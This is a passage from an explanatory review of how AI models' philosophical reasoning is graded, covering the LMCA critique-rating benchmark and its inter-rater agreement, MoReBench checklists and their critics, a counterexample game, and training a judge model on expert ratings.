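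Raters read both the position and the critique fairly literally. If the position is only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, a critique that the system elects more extremists gets a centrality of 0, because nobody claimed that the system was better overall. If a position has two plausible readings, the rater mainly scores the critique on the reading under which the critique does worse. This makes vague positions harder to criticize successfully. Vague critiques lose points for clarity and probably for strength too.

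The overall rating starts from strength times centrality, which the rater then adjusts for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Cooper and colleagues give two examples. Insight and good writing might lift a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation written in unclear, rambling and mistaken prose might get 0.5 instead of 1.0. The loss in the second example is five times the gain in the first. If these examples are typical, insight that doesn't refute anything adds little to the rating, and the rubric may undervalue it.

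### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. According to the position, both premises are descriptive, because the first reports what someone believes and the second reports that her beliefs are true.

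The first critique grants that the argument is valid but objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word appears there only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so the premise makes no moral claim. Someone who believes there are no moral obligations could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The critique therefore objects to the wrong part of the argument.

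The paper's third critique attacks premise 2. The argument works only if "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" covers her moral beliefs, and so implies that whenever she believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. That is a strong moral claim, so the position does have an "ought" in its premises, though not in the premise the first critic named.

Cooper gave the first critique a centrality of 1, because the position fails if one of its premises isn't descriptive, and a strength of 0. She rated it 0 overall, and her colleagues Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen rated it 0 and 0.05. All three gave the third critique a strength of 1, and their overall ratings were 1, 0.95 and 1.

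Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 overall. Its written reasoning started correctly by noting that premise 1 describes a belief, but then concluded that the premise smuggles in moral content through what is believed. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. It was also one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset.

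The human ratings are open to question too. Cooper gave the first critique a correctness of 0, which should mean that every statement in it is wrong. But its first statement, that the argument is valid, is true. Oesterheld's rating of 0.2 seems to fit the rubric better.

Even the third critique has a reply. Premise 2 implies only conditionals, of the form "if Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do this, then we ought to". If she had no moral beliefs, it would not imply that anyone ought to do anything. A defender could therefore deny that premise 2 is a moral claim, and say that the moral conclusion comes from combining it with a fact about Aunt Dahlia, which was the point of the argument. It is hard to say whether this reply works, because that depends on what makes a claim a moral one, but the question is open enough that three perfect scores for strength look a little generous.

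### Working out the loss

Cooper and colleagues score a model by calculating a loss, a number that grows as the model's ratings move away from a human's. The obvious measures have drawbacks. For example, mean squared error (the average of the squared differences) can fall even when a model knows nothing more about philosophy. Suppose human ratings were all either 0 or 1, and a model could tell which was which 80% of the time. Its error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answered 0.2 or 0.8. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few of the best models of 2025 had a lower squared error on the overall rating than someone who gave every critique the dataset's average rating of a little over 0.3.

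They use two measures of their own. The first, the custom weighted loss, averages the gaps between the human's ratings and the model's. When the human rates clarity at 0.5 or above, the formula is:

loss = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.05 × dead-weight gap + 0.05 × single-issue gap

The weights add up to 1, so a loss of 0.2 means the ratings differ by 0.2 on a weighted average. The overall rating gets half the weight, and the remaining ratings split the other half in the ratio 4:2:2:1:1. The loss uses only the product of centrality and strength because raters often can't tell the two apart. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a criterion that doesn't matter much. One rater could call this a central objection that fails, and another a successful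 objection to something peripheral, but the product should be about the same for both.

If the human rates clarity below 0.5, the loss is half the overall gap plus half the clarity gap. A person who can't tell what a critique means can't rate its strength reliably, so there is no point in scoring a model on how well it matches that rating.

The first Aunt Dahlia critique has a clarity of 1, so the longer formula applies:

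| Term | Cooper | Opus 4 | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 0.73 |

Opus 4's average loss over the whole dataset was 0.242, so its loss on this critique was about three times as high as usual. By the same formula, Oesterheld's ratings of the critique differ from Cooper's by 0.02, and Nguyen's by 0.045.

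Most of the 0.73 comes from Opus 4 wrongly rating the critique as a refutation of the position. The overall rating starts from strength times centrality, so this one error accounts for both the 0.45 and the 0.18. In practice, about 70% of the weight in the custom loss depends on how accurately the model rates how far a critique refutes its target.

### Ranking critiques of the same position

The second measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, uses only how a model ranks critiques of the same position. For each pair, the error is zero if the model prefers the same critique as the human, the difference between the human's two overall ratings if it prefers the other one, and half that difference if it rates them equally. Suppose a human gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43. A model that reverses them has an error of only 0.02, which is reasonable because the human might have reversed them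 on another day. Cooper and colleagues average the errors over all pairs for a position, then over positions.

Reversing the two Aunt Dahlia critiques would give a model a ranking error of 1.0, the difference between Cooper's ratings of 1 and 0. A model that gave the bad critique 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would have an error of 0, so the ranking error can miss a serious misjudgment if the model rates the better critique even higher. It also can't use positions with only one critique, which are common in the dataset. But it doesn't change if a model is generally too generous or too harsh, which strongly affects the custom loss.

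A model can do better than another on ranking error and worse on the custom loss. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash put critiques in order better than the smaller GPT-5 nano, with a ranking error of 0.118 against 0.152, but its custom loss was worse, at 0.375 against 0.312. The most likely explanation is that Gemini's scores were further from the human scale even though their order was better.

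GPT-5 came first on both measures, with a ranking error of 0.080 and a custom loss of 0.211. Two small models did no better than random guessing, which had a ranking error of 0.173. At the time, letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086 with extra reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy.

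### How closely the raters agreed

The simplest evidence of inter-rater agreement comes from critiques that Cooper and one other person both rated. In each case the paper gives the other person's custom loss against Cooper's first ratings, before any discussion could bring them together, and GPT-5's loss beside it:

| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
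| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.208 ± 0.018 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.211 ± 0.026 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 ± 0.023 | 0.204 ± 0.033 |

Each colleague's ratings were closer to Cooper's than the best 2025 model's were. The difference was moderate, about 0.05 to 0.07, and for Kastner the margins of error overlap. Humans who had spent hours with the same rubric still differed by about 0.15 on a typical item. Part of that difference comes from inconsistency in Cooper's own ratings, some of which she later revised.

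The team also ran a more thorough test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52 critiques, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. No one saw anyone else's ratings at this stage. The raters then discussed their differences for 7 to 8 hours in two meetings, and for some time in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the texts, not because others disagreed.

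The raters' average distance from the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's distance from the same average was 0.169.

The figures from after the discussion are somewhat biased in the humans' favor. Each rater's own rating is part of the group average, and GPT-5's isn't. With four raters, a person's distance from the average of the other three is about a third larger than their distance from the average of all four. The discussion also brought the human ratings closer together, and GPT-5 took no part in it. The comparison with Cooper's first ratings is fairer, because the second rater and the model both had to predict someone else's judgment.

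Before the meetings, and before she saw the others' ratings, Cooper double-checked most of her own. Her first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123 and her checked ratings by 0.077, a reduction of more than a third. She had the judgments of the best model judges available while she checked, but they seemed to help little compared with the checking itself. This suggests that a good part of the disagreement between careful raters comes from oversights, which more time can fix.

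### What they disagreed about

Large disagreements between raters most often arose because they read a text differently. One position in the dataset is a blog post by Oesterheld about whether probabilities for one's own location in the world matter if they never affect what one should do. Even with Oesterheld on the team, raters disagreed about whether the post's main conclusion was that questions about these probabilities are still important, or whether that was only one of several conclusions. The answer determines how central a critique of the post's opening assumption is.

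Vague critiques caused similar trouble. Models sometimes make a correct point, apparently by accident, then show that they haven't understood it. Raters disagreed about how much credit the point deserved. They also disagreed about how much background to assume. For example, one position is that choosing a deaf embryo in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby, and a critic replies that an act can only be wrong if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find this view appealing at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. Raters who consider those objections will rate the critique lower than raters who don't.

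When strength ratings fell between about 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, raters sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference. Differences near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.1, usually had one. Disagreements about correctness often arose because raters misjudged by eye what share of a text was true, and these were easy to clear up.

After discussion, all but three of the large disagreements in the 52-critique test shrank to 0.3 or less. That is a loose standard of agreement, since 0.3 is the difference between a critique that poses a significant problem for a position and one that comes close to refuting it.

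One was about interpretation, with raters continuing to find each other's readings implausible.

Another was about an intuition pump, an imagined case meant to prompt a reaction in the reader. The position being criticized holds that poverty doesn't make people unfree, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic asks readers to compare a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint all their lives, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique a strength of 0.3 and an overall rating of 0.35. The other raters gave it strengths of 0.7 to 0.83 and overall ratings of 0.7 to 0.78.

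The last was about which considerations a position's proponent can be assumed to have already weighed. The position is that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critic answers that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ran from 0.13 (Oesterheld) to 0.70 (Kastner), with Nguyen at 0.40 and Cooper at 0.45. A rater who thinks anyone proposing forced relocation must already have weighed that right will give the critic little credit for bringing it up.

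The case of the missing legs is the most worrying for the argument-analysis standard because it is a counterexample, and handling counterexamples is one of the standard's four demands. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of such cases depended on their own intuitions, which tend to match the conclusions they accept. This is a single item, but the disagreement is of the same kind as the one between Timmerman and a defender of Singer over Lisa and the ponds.

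In another case, though, the raters largely agreed about the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. Pryor's assurance amounts to the claim that this is normal. Cooper and colleagues report that disagreement over conclusions caused much less trouble than disagreement over interpretation, and conclude that rating arguments substantially reduces subjectivity without removing it. The evidence supports that conclusion for this group of raters.

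### One main rater and her colleagues

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper. Oesterheld rated 211, Kastner 130, Nguyen 103, Gloor 43 and Finnveden 25. Cooper's ratings are therefore the standard for most of the dataset, and the other raters' scores mostly serve to check them.

If Cooper's rating is the reference, her three colleagues have losses of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.40 on the item about legs, all well above GPT-5's average. A model that agreed with most of the experts would therefore be marked down. On an item that only Cooper rated, nobody would know whether most of the others disagreed with her. Large disagreements like this one were rare among the 52 critiques, so the effect on a model's average is probably small. They could still matter to someone who trains a model on the ratings, as in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, because a model can learn one person's leanings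 as easily as good judgment.

The dataset has grown faster than the number of second ratings. The paper lists 1,458 ratings of 951 critiques, or about 0.53 ratings per critique beyond the first. The August 2026 version of the dataset has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques, or about 0.46. At least 782 of those critiques have only one rating, and Cooper gave that rating in all but at most 16 cases.

Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner, who checked her ratings, co-authored the paper with her, and by August 2026 all four worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. They helped develop the rubric or learned it from the people who did, and they discussed the same examples at length. Some of their agreement must come from this. The LMCA rubric is also meant to produce agreement, and it settles in advance many questions that other philosophers would want to argue about. For instance,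 a rater who thinks the best critique is the one that changes how we see a problem has to put that opinion aside, because the overall rating starts from strength times centrality.

The finding that conclusions cause little disagreement has a similar weakness, because raters who mostly accept the same conclusions could easily produce it. The six raters certainly differed on some conclusions, and Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results. But they don't report how widely the six differed in their philosophical views, so readers can't tell how hard the test was.

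The agreement shows that a small group of people who know each other's thinking can apply a detailed rubric to philosophical critiques and get similar numbers, more similar than the best model of 2025 could manage. Plenty of university grading probably doesn't reach that level of agreement. Whether the numbers measure the quality of critiques is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, recommends that people who build a benchmark justify its construct validity. For LMCA the main justification is that its ratings follow a sensible rubric and that more capable models match them better. The second point is weak evidence, because more capable models would also be better at matching a sophisticated but idiosyncratic rater.

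The missing experiment is to give the rubric and 50 critiques to philosophers who have never met the LMCA team, including some who work outside the analytic tradition, and compare their ratings with Cooper's. Short items take 5 to 15 minutes each, so each philosopher would need only a day or two.

### The 2026 scores

The August 2026 release changed how models are scored. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is now the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

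The change removes the problem of generous and harsh models, because adding 0.2 to all of a model's ratings doesn't affect the correlation. Unlike the ranking error, the correlation can also use positions that have only one critique. However, the other six ratings no longer affect the score, so a model could misjudge the correctness and clarity of every critique and still do well if its overall ratings were good.

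Outside users don't all score models this way. In September 2026, Dhoot and colleagues used a shared subset of 287 positions and 763 critiques, compared their models' ratings with those of one reference rater, and reported the older custom loss. They also had to give one family of models four times as much room for reasoning, because most of its answers ran out of space. Their numbers, the paper's numbers and the index's numbers can't be compared with each other:

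| Version | Positions | Critiques | Standard for comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 442 | 951 | Mainly Cooper's ratings | Custom loss and ranking error (lower is better) |
| Subset in Dhoot and colleagues | 287 | 763 | One reference rater | Custom loss (lower is better) |
| August 2026 release | 560 | 1,461 | Average of the available experts | Correlation × 100 (higher is better) |

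On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, 73.6 (± 2.1) against an estimated ceiling of about 91. LMCA has the largest weight in the index. Some models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, were their companies' best on many outside tests but not on this index. Cooper and colleagues found that scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 with no sign of flattening, and loosely estimated that models would start to reach the limit of LMCA around August 2027. Models released since August 2026 may well have passed 73.6.

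The team estimated that limit, a score of about 85, from inter-rater agreement. This assumes that how much the experts disagree is a fair guide to how far each of them is from the best possible rating. But disagreement among the experts can't reveal a bias they all share. If they do share one, a model with perfect judgment would score below 85, and a model that had picked up the bias could score higher than the model with perfect judgment. Once models score close to 85, further gains will be hard to interpret without ratings from people outside the group.

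## Automating the grading: checklists and model judges

Rating philosophy by hand, as the LMCA team does, is slow for a company comparing a dozen models on thousands of answers, and impractical during training, when everything a model writes needs a score. Graders can speed up the work by breaking quality into a checklist and having a cheap model check each item, or by training a model to predict the rating an expert would give. With either method, the model's scores may reflect the reasoning or only its outward form.

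### Rebuilding arguments from an encyclopedia

Reconstruction looks like the easiest part of argument analysis to automate, because the answer is a short list of premises and a conclusion. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* They had Qwen3.7-Max rewrite arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics as explicit premises and conclusions. Expert review then removed about a third of the reconstructions, for example because the paraphrase was unfaithful or the premises didn't justify the conclusion.

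In a "forward" question, a model sees the premises and the source passage and has to state the conclusion. In a "backward" question, it sees the conclusion and the passage and has to state the premises. One sample question uses the experience machine, an imagined device that guarantees its user maximum pleasure but cuts them off from reality:

1. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine.
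2. It is not irrational to refuse it.
3. Refusing is rational because real friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable in themselves.
4. Therefore, pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

A model judge compares each claim in the answer with each claim in the key. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that match the key, and recall is the share of the key's claims that the answer contains. The score, called F1, combines them:

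F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that offers four conclusions, one of them correct, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. All of them recovered premises better than conclusions, by about 0.08 on average. Naming the moral theory or supplying the whole article made little difference.

Kierans and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning and found that it stayed on the task. It lost points for how it divided and worded its conclusions, rather than for failing to reconstruct moral arguments or balking at views it had learned to resist. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the key had one, stated the conclusion more abstractly than the key did, or split one claim in two. For example, one conclusion in the key is that deception and promise-breaking are both wrong even when they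 cause no pain. A model that made this two separate claims could get zero, because neither half matched the whole.

Three follow-up experiments on five newer models tested this explanation. Changing the output format had the largest effect, especially telling the model how many premises to give:

| Model | Gain in F1 from knowing the number | F1 when told the number | F1 when asked for all premises |
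|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.177 | 0.665 | 0.488 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.160 | 0.679 | 0.519 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.662 | 0.510 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.143 | 0.604 | 0.461 |

Asking for only the most likely conclusion was riskier, because a wrong guess scores zero. GPT-5.1's score rose to 0.667, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 0.200.

Kierans and colleagues next removed the source passage from the forward questions. Scores rarely fell by much and often rose, with Gemini 3.1 Pro gaining between 0.13 and 0.27. The researchers infer that models have already learned these famous arguments and that the passage leads them to list extra claims. A simpler possible explanation is that when an argument is valid and all its premises are on the page, a reader shouldn't need the passage to see what follows.

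The last experiment added a paragraph explaining what counts as an argument. When the question also named the theory, this raised three models' scores by about 0.07 to 0.11 and left Gemini 3.1 Pro's flat.

Each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 under the conditions that suited it best. These scores overstate their performance, because Kierans and colleagues chose the conditions after seeing the results. With one set of instructions for all the models, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 kept a lead of about 0.09, nearly all of it on forward questions. So format and framing explain much of the low scores, but probably not all of the differences between models.

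The answer key has problems too. In the experience machine argument, lines 1 and 2 already entail the conclusion, so a model that gave only those two premises would lose a third of the recall and score 0.8 for a reconstruction that many logic teachers would prefer. In the argument about deception, one premise says that acts with intrinsically bad effects are wrong *in the absence of overriding defeating factors*, but the conclusion drops that condition, which makes the argument invalid. A model that restored the condition would improve on the key, but its answer might not be counted as a match.

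Kierans and colleagues concede that overlap with a key can't capture validity. They also report that their judge agreed only moderately with a human grader (Cohen's kappa was about 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). No humans have taken the test, so nobody knows what a philosopher would score.

### Ticking off considerations

Most moral dilemmas have no single best argument to put in an answer key, so Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, asked experts what any good answer should contain. The 53 experts, all with training in moral philosophy and almost two thirds with doctorates, wrote checklists for 1,000 dilemmas. The checklists contain 23,018 items, each with a weight between +3 for something critically important and −3 for a critical fault. A second expert reviewed every checklist.

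In one dilemma, a climbing team in the Himalayas is close to a summit where it could collect unique medical data. Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Maya, a physiologist and Alex's close friend, thinks the team can go on safely. The leader has minutes to decide. An answer earns 3 points for stating a clear conclusion, 3 for explaining how the reasoning justifies it, 2 for noting that Alex is the strongest climber and 3 for acknowledging that Maya appears to want to go on. It loses credit for calling either choice universally correct, or for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya. The score is the share of the 51 possible points that an answer earns by meeting the positive items and avoiding the negative ones.

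Suppose an answer argues that a leader may not gamble with the life of someone too confused to consent, that Alex is too confused to consent, that going on would gamble with Alex's life, and that the team must therefore turn back. This argument is valid and its premises are explicit, but on a generous count it gets only 17 of 51 points: 11 for summarizing the dilemma, drawing a conclusion, justifying it and matching it to the values in the analysis, and 6 for avoiding the two faults. An answer that mentions a dozen considerations and connects them loosely could easily score twice as much.

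Chiu and colleagues intended something like this. They told their experts not to rely on any moral theory or tie items to one line of argument. But this choice means that MoReBench fits the argument-analysis standard only loosely. About 39% of its items concern identifying what is relevant, compared with 24% that concern how an answer weighs and connects its considerations. A judge that checks one item at a time also never has to decide whether the argument as a whole works.

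The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gets a one-line instruction to decide whether the response meets the checklist item. Two human experts agreed closely when they marked the same answers (a kappa of 0.75), and the judge matched the human labels with an F1 of at least 76 out of 100 for every group of answers checked. The best judge tested scored 77 and cost about 80 times as much.

Chiu and colleagues mainly graded models' "thinking traces", the working that a model writes before its final answer. For many commercial models, only a summary of this working is available. The 14 models satisfied 81% of the items on avoiding harmful advice but 48% of those on logical process. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suspect that small models write out more of their steps, which gives them more chances to satisfy an item. When they adjusted the scores for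 length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. This change suggests that the original scores depended heavily on how much a model wrote.

The paper's own example of good reasoning shows another weakness. An AI chess tutor notices that students have come to rely on it, and one checklist item requires the answer to consider that stunted thinking will hurt the students in tournaments. GPT-5-mini passed this item. Its trace includes the coaches' worry about critical thinking and the approaching championship, but both facts are in the dilemma itself, and the trace never includes the point that the students would play worse.

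Chiu and colleagues also asked experts to write careful answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. One group argued for one side of each dilemma and a second group for the other, and they averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The similar scores are good evidence that the checklists don't favour a particular conclusion. They also suggest that even philosophers' careful answers satisfy only about half of a checklist. That figure is uncertain, because Chiu and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 1 but print a formula that runs from −1 to 1. On the second scale, 0.53 would mean about three quarters of the points.

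### Are the checklists unfair to models?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. Philosophers wrote its checklists and models wrote answers, so the two groups never did the same task. Zhu and Lazar had models write checklists too, using MoReBench's instructions. They collected no human answers, so they compare human checklists with model checklists.

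Zhu and Lazar used MoReBench's judge to look for each human item in the model's list on 100 dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of the human content, GPT-5.4's 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84%. The same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models knew the considerations but left some out of their answers, which seems fair, since a good answer rarely mentions everything.

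The small models' results make the high coverage harder to interpret. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, covered 81% of the human content, although its answers scored only 54. Perhaps the considerations are easy to list, or perhaps the check is easy to pass because a list of 20 or more broad items will contain something close to almost any human item. A checklist written for a different dilemma would make a good control. Zhu and Lazar also compared the lists using numerical measures of text similarity, and found no close match in the models' lists for 46.5% of the human concepts. They warn that this method can miss two phrasings of the same idea, so the true overlap is probably between the two estimates.

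Models also listed considerations that the philosophers had left out. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the humans, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 items found only in a model's list and 2,542 found only in the human one. But about 45% of the models' extra items were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or suggesting steps to take. Zhu and Lazar admit that some of these may not count as moral considerations. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique items than the models, 917 to 878.

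One dilemma asks whether a music journalist should write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's list included the points that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist may write the feature anyway. GPT-5.4's list was the only one to include the journalist's lifelong love of the band as a possible source of bias, which is a good point. It also included advice to consult an editor, which would apply to nearly any newsroom dilemma.

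Zhu and Lazar also criticize how models word checklist items. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, the human-written item required an answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for a large, active dog. GPT-5.4's item required the answer to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. The same answer failed the human item but passed GPT-5.4's. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers satisfied the human version 81% of the time and the model version 89%.

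They then had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 human-written items on the 500 public dilemmas against MoReBench's rule that an item should appear in most good answers. GPT-5.4 rewrote the items that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The rewriting changed 44% of the items and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

MoReBench's instructions do contain this rule, and many of the human items break it. But the instructions also tell experts to make each item highly specific to the case, and the rewriting removed much of that specificity. One original item, about a patient who hesitates to take prescribed medication, required the point that ignoring a therapist's advice could set a bad precedent. Its replacement requires only that the answer address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and consider the patient's reasons for hesitating, so an answer can satisfy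 it by covering the topic without making the original point. After the change, all five models that Zhu and Lazar rescored in detail satisfied at least 94% of the rewritten items. Overall, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2.

If nearly everyone gets 90 on a checklist, it can't separate good answers from adequate ones. By contrast, some small models from 2025 did no better than random guessing at judging critiques on LMCA, so naming the considerations in a case seems to be a different ability from judging whether an objection succeeds. Zhu and Lazar also used three models to check that the human lists were less general, and all three ranked them last, behind the lists of 14 models. But a model's judgment of what most good answers contain may be based partly on what models usually write.

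Zhu and Lazar's paper gives good reason not to read MoReBench's low scores as proof of poor moral reasoning, but much weaker reason to think the reasoning is good. They say that without human answers they can't tell whether agreeing with 60% of a checklist is better or worse than a person would do.

Both papers also give models dilemmas in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. When Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details in *Discerning What Matters*, several models did significantly worse than humans at finding them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' moral competence in *Beyond Verdicts* and judged that only one gave models raw information to sift. Nearly all of the 27 papers that assessed the quality of models' reasoning relied on people to do it.

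Snoswell and colleagues instead recommend dividing a moral justification into steps and comparing the model with human experts at each one, under several moral theories. They look for a valid argument that picks out the relevant features of a case and links them to reasons. This is much closer to the argument-analysis standard than a checklist is, because an answer can mention every topic and still fail at a step. They are also unusually explicit about their tradition, describing themselves as analytic moral philosophers and philosophically trained computer scientists. They propose the method but do not test it, and other researchers would still have to automate each step.

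### A lenient judge of counterexamples

To check a counterexample, a judge has to decide what the imagined case shows. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested models on an exercise at least as old as Plato's *Republic*. In that dialogue, Cephalus explains justice as paying back debts, and Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon, goes mad and wants it back.

They started from simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun." One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 ran 1,200 cycles alone, and a mix of three models from different companies ran 6,000.

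Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then rated 60 of the counterexamples that Opus had written, and Opus judged the same 60. On average the humans accepted 32% of them and Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a human rater and Opus gave opposite verdicts, the human had rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted.

Opus still agreed with individual human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. Its kappa with each rater ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, compared with 0.10 to 0.38 for pairs of humans. Someone who checked only these figures might accept Opus as a sixth rater and end up with almost twice as many counterexamples graded as successful.

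Everyone accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun, since poker is still a game. Another counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, and four of the five humans denied that it was a game. Opus accepted it and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists. Opus generally quoted clauses of the definition and suggested refinements, while the humans wrote things like "classic!" and "seems totally fine". Opus's verdicts aren't better just because its comments look more like philosophical argument. But "lenient" here only means more generous than five people who often disagreed with each other, so Opus could still be right about make-believe. Opus was also grading its own work in this sample, so we can't tell from the ratings whether it would be as generous to work by others.

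Over 50 rounds, the mixed models' definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. By Opus's ratings, the definitions stopped becoming more accurate after about the second round, while the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Since Opus accepts more counterexamples than people do, the true share is probably below 9%. The models kept revising definitions that the latest objection hadn't refuted. Despite instructions not to merely list exceptions, their definitions turned into lists.

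This is a warning for the argument-analysis standard, because each repair makes a definition more explicit and protects it against one more case. A grader who counted only explicitness and the number of cases handled would see steady progress. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may treat length as a sign of quality. They didn't have people play the same game for 50 rounds, so it isn't clear that humans would do better. Two of the three models in the mix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also now old.

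### Training a judge on expert ratings

If a general-purpose model is too generous as a judge, training it on expert ratings may correct it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt using the LMCA ratings and Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized model. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads a position and a critique and has to reply with a single digit from 0 to 9.
2. Before replying, a model assigns a probability to each digit. The team takes the average, weighted by probability, as the rating. If the model gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, the rating is 7.4. The model writes out no reasoning, and the team doesn't need to ask it several times.
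3. Training adjusts a small set of added weights so that the probabilities gather in a bell curve around the expert's rating. A near miss costs little and a wild one costs a lot. If training had matched only the average, the model could have put half its probability on each end of the scale to represent a middling critique.
4. The team repeats this with five different divisions of the data into training and test critiques, and passes over the training data three times.

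Skipping the written reasoning made Qwen's judgments only slightly worse. Its ranking error, which measures how badly a judge orders critiques of the same position, was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose by a larger proportion, from 0.050 with reasoning to 0.065 without it.

Training improved the judge on all five test sets. It closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8, and often brought Qwen level with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or below:

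| Worthless critiques written by | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or above before training | Scored 0.9 or above after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Humans | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, Qwen scored critiques far too high, especially those written by models. It gave top marks to about 17 of the 58 model-written critiques and 4 of the 42 human-written ones. The team's first guess is that Qwen was treating fluent, confident prose as a sign of quality. The LMCA team's selection process may also have caused some of the difference, since it let in some critiques that model judges had overrated. The team thinks this effect was fairly weak, since nobody had chosen the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

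The zeros in the last column are impressive, but they have two possible explanations. The judge may have learned to recognize what is wrong with an empty critique, or it may have taken the shortcut that Cooper and colleagues worried about and learned to penalize writing that sounds like a model's. A judge that took the shortcut would be useless for grading philosophy written by AI, because it would also mark down the good work.

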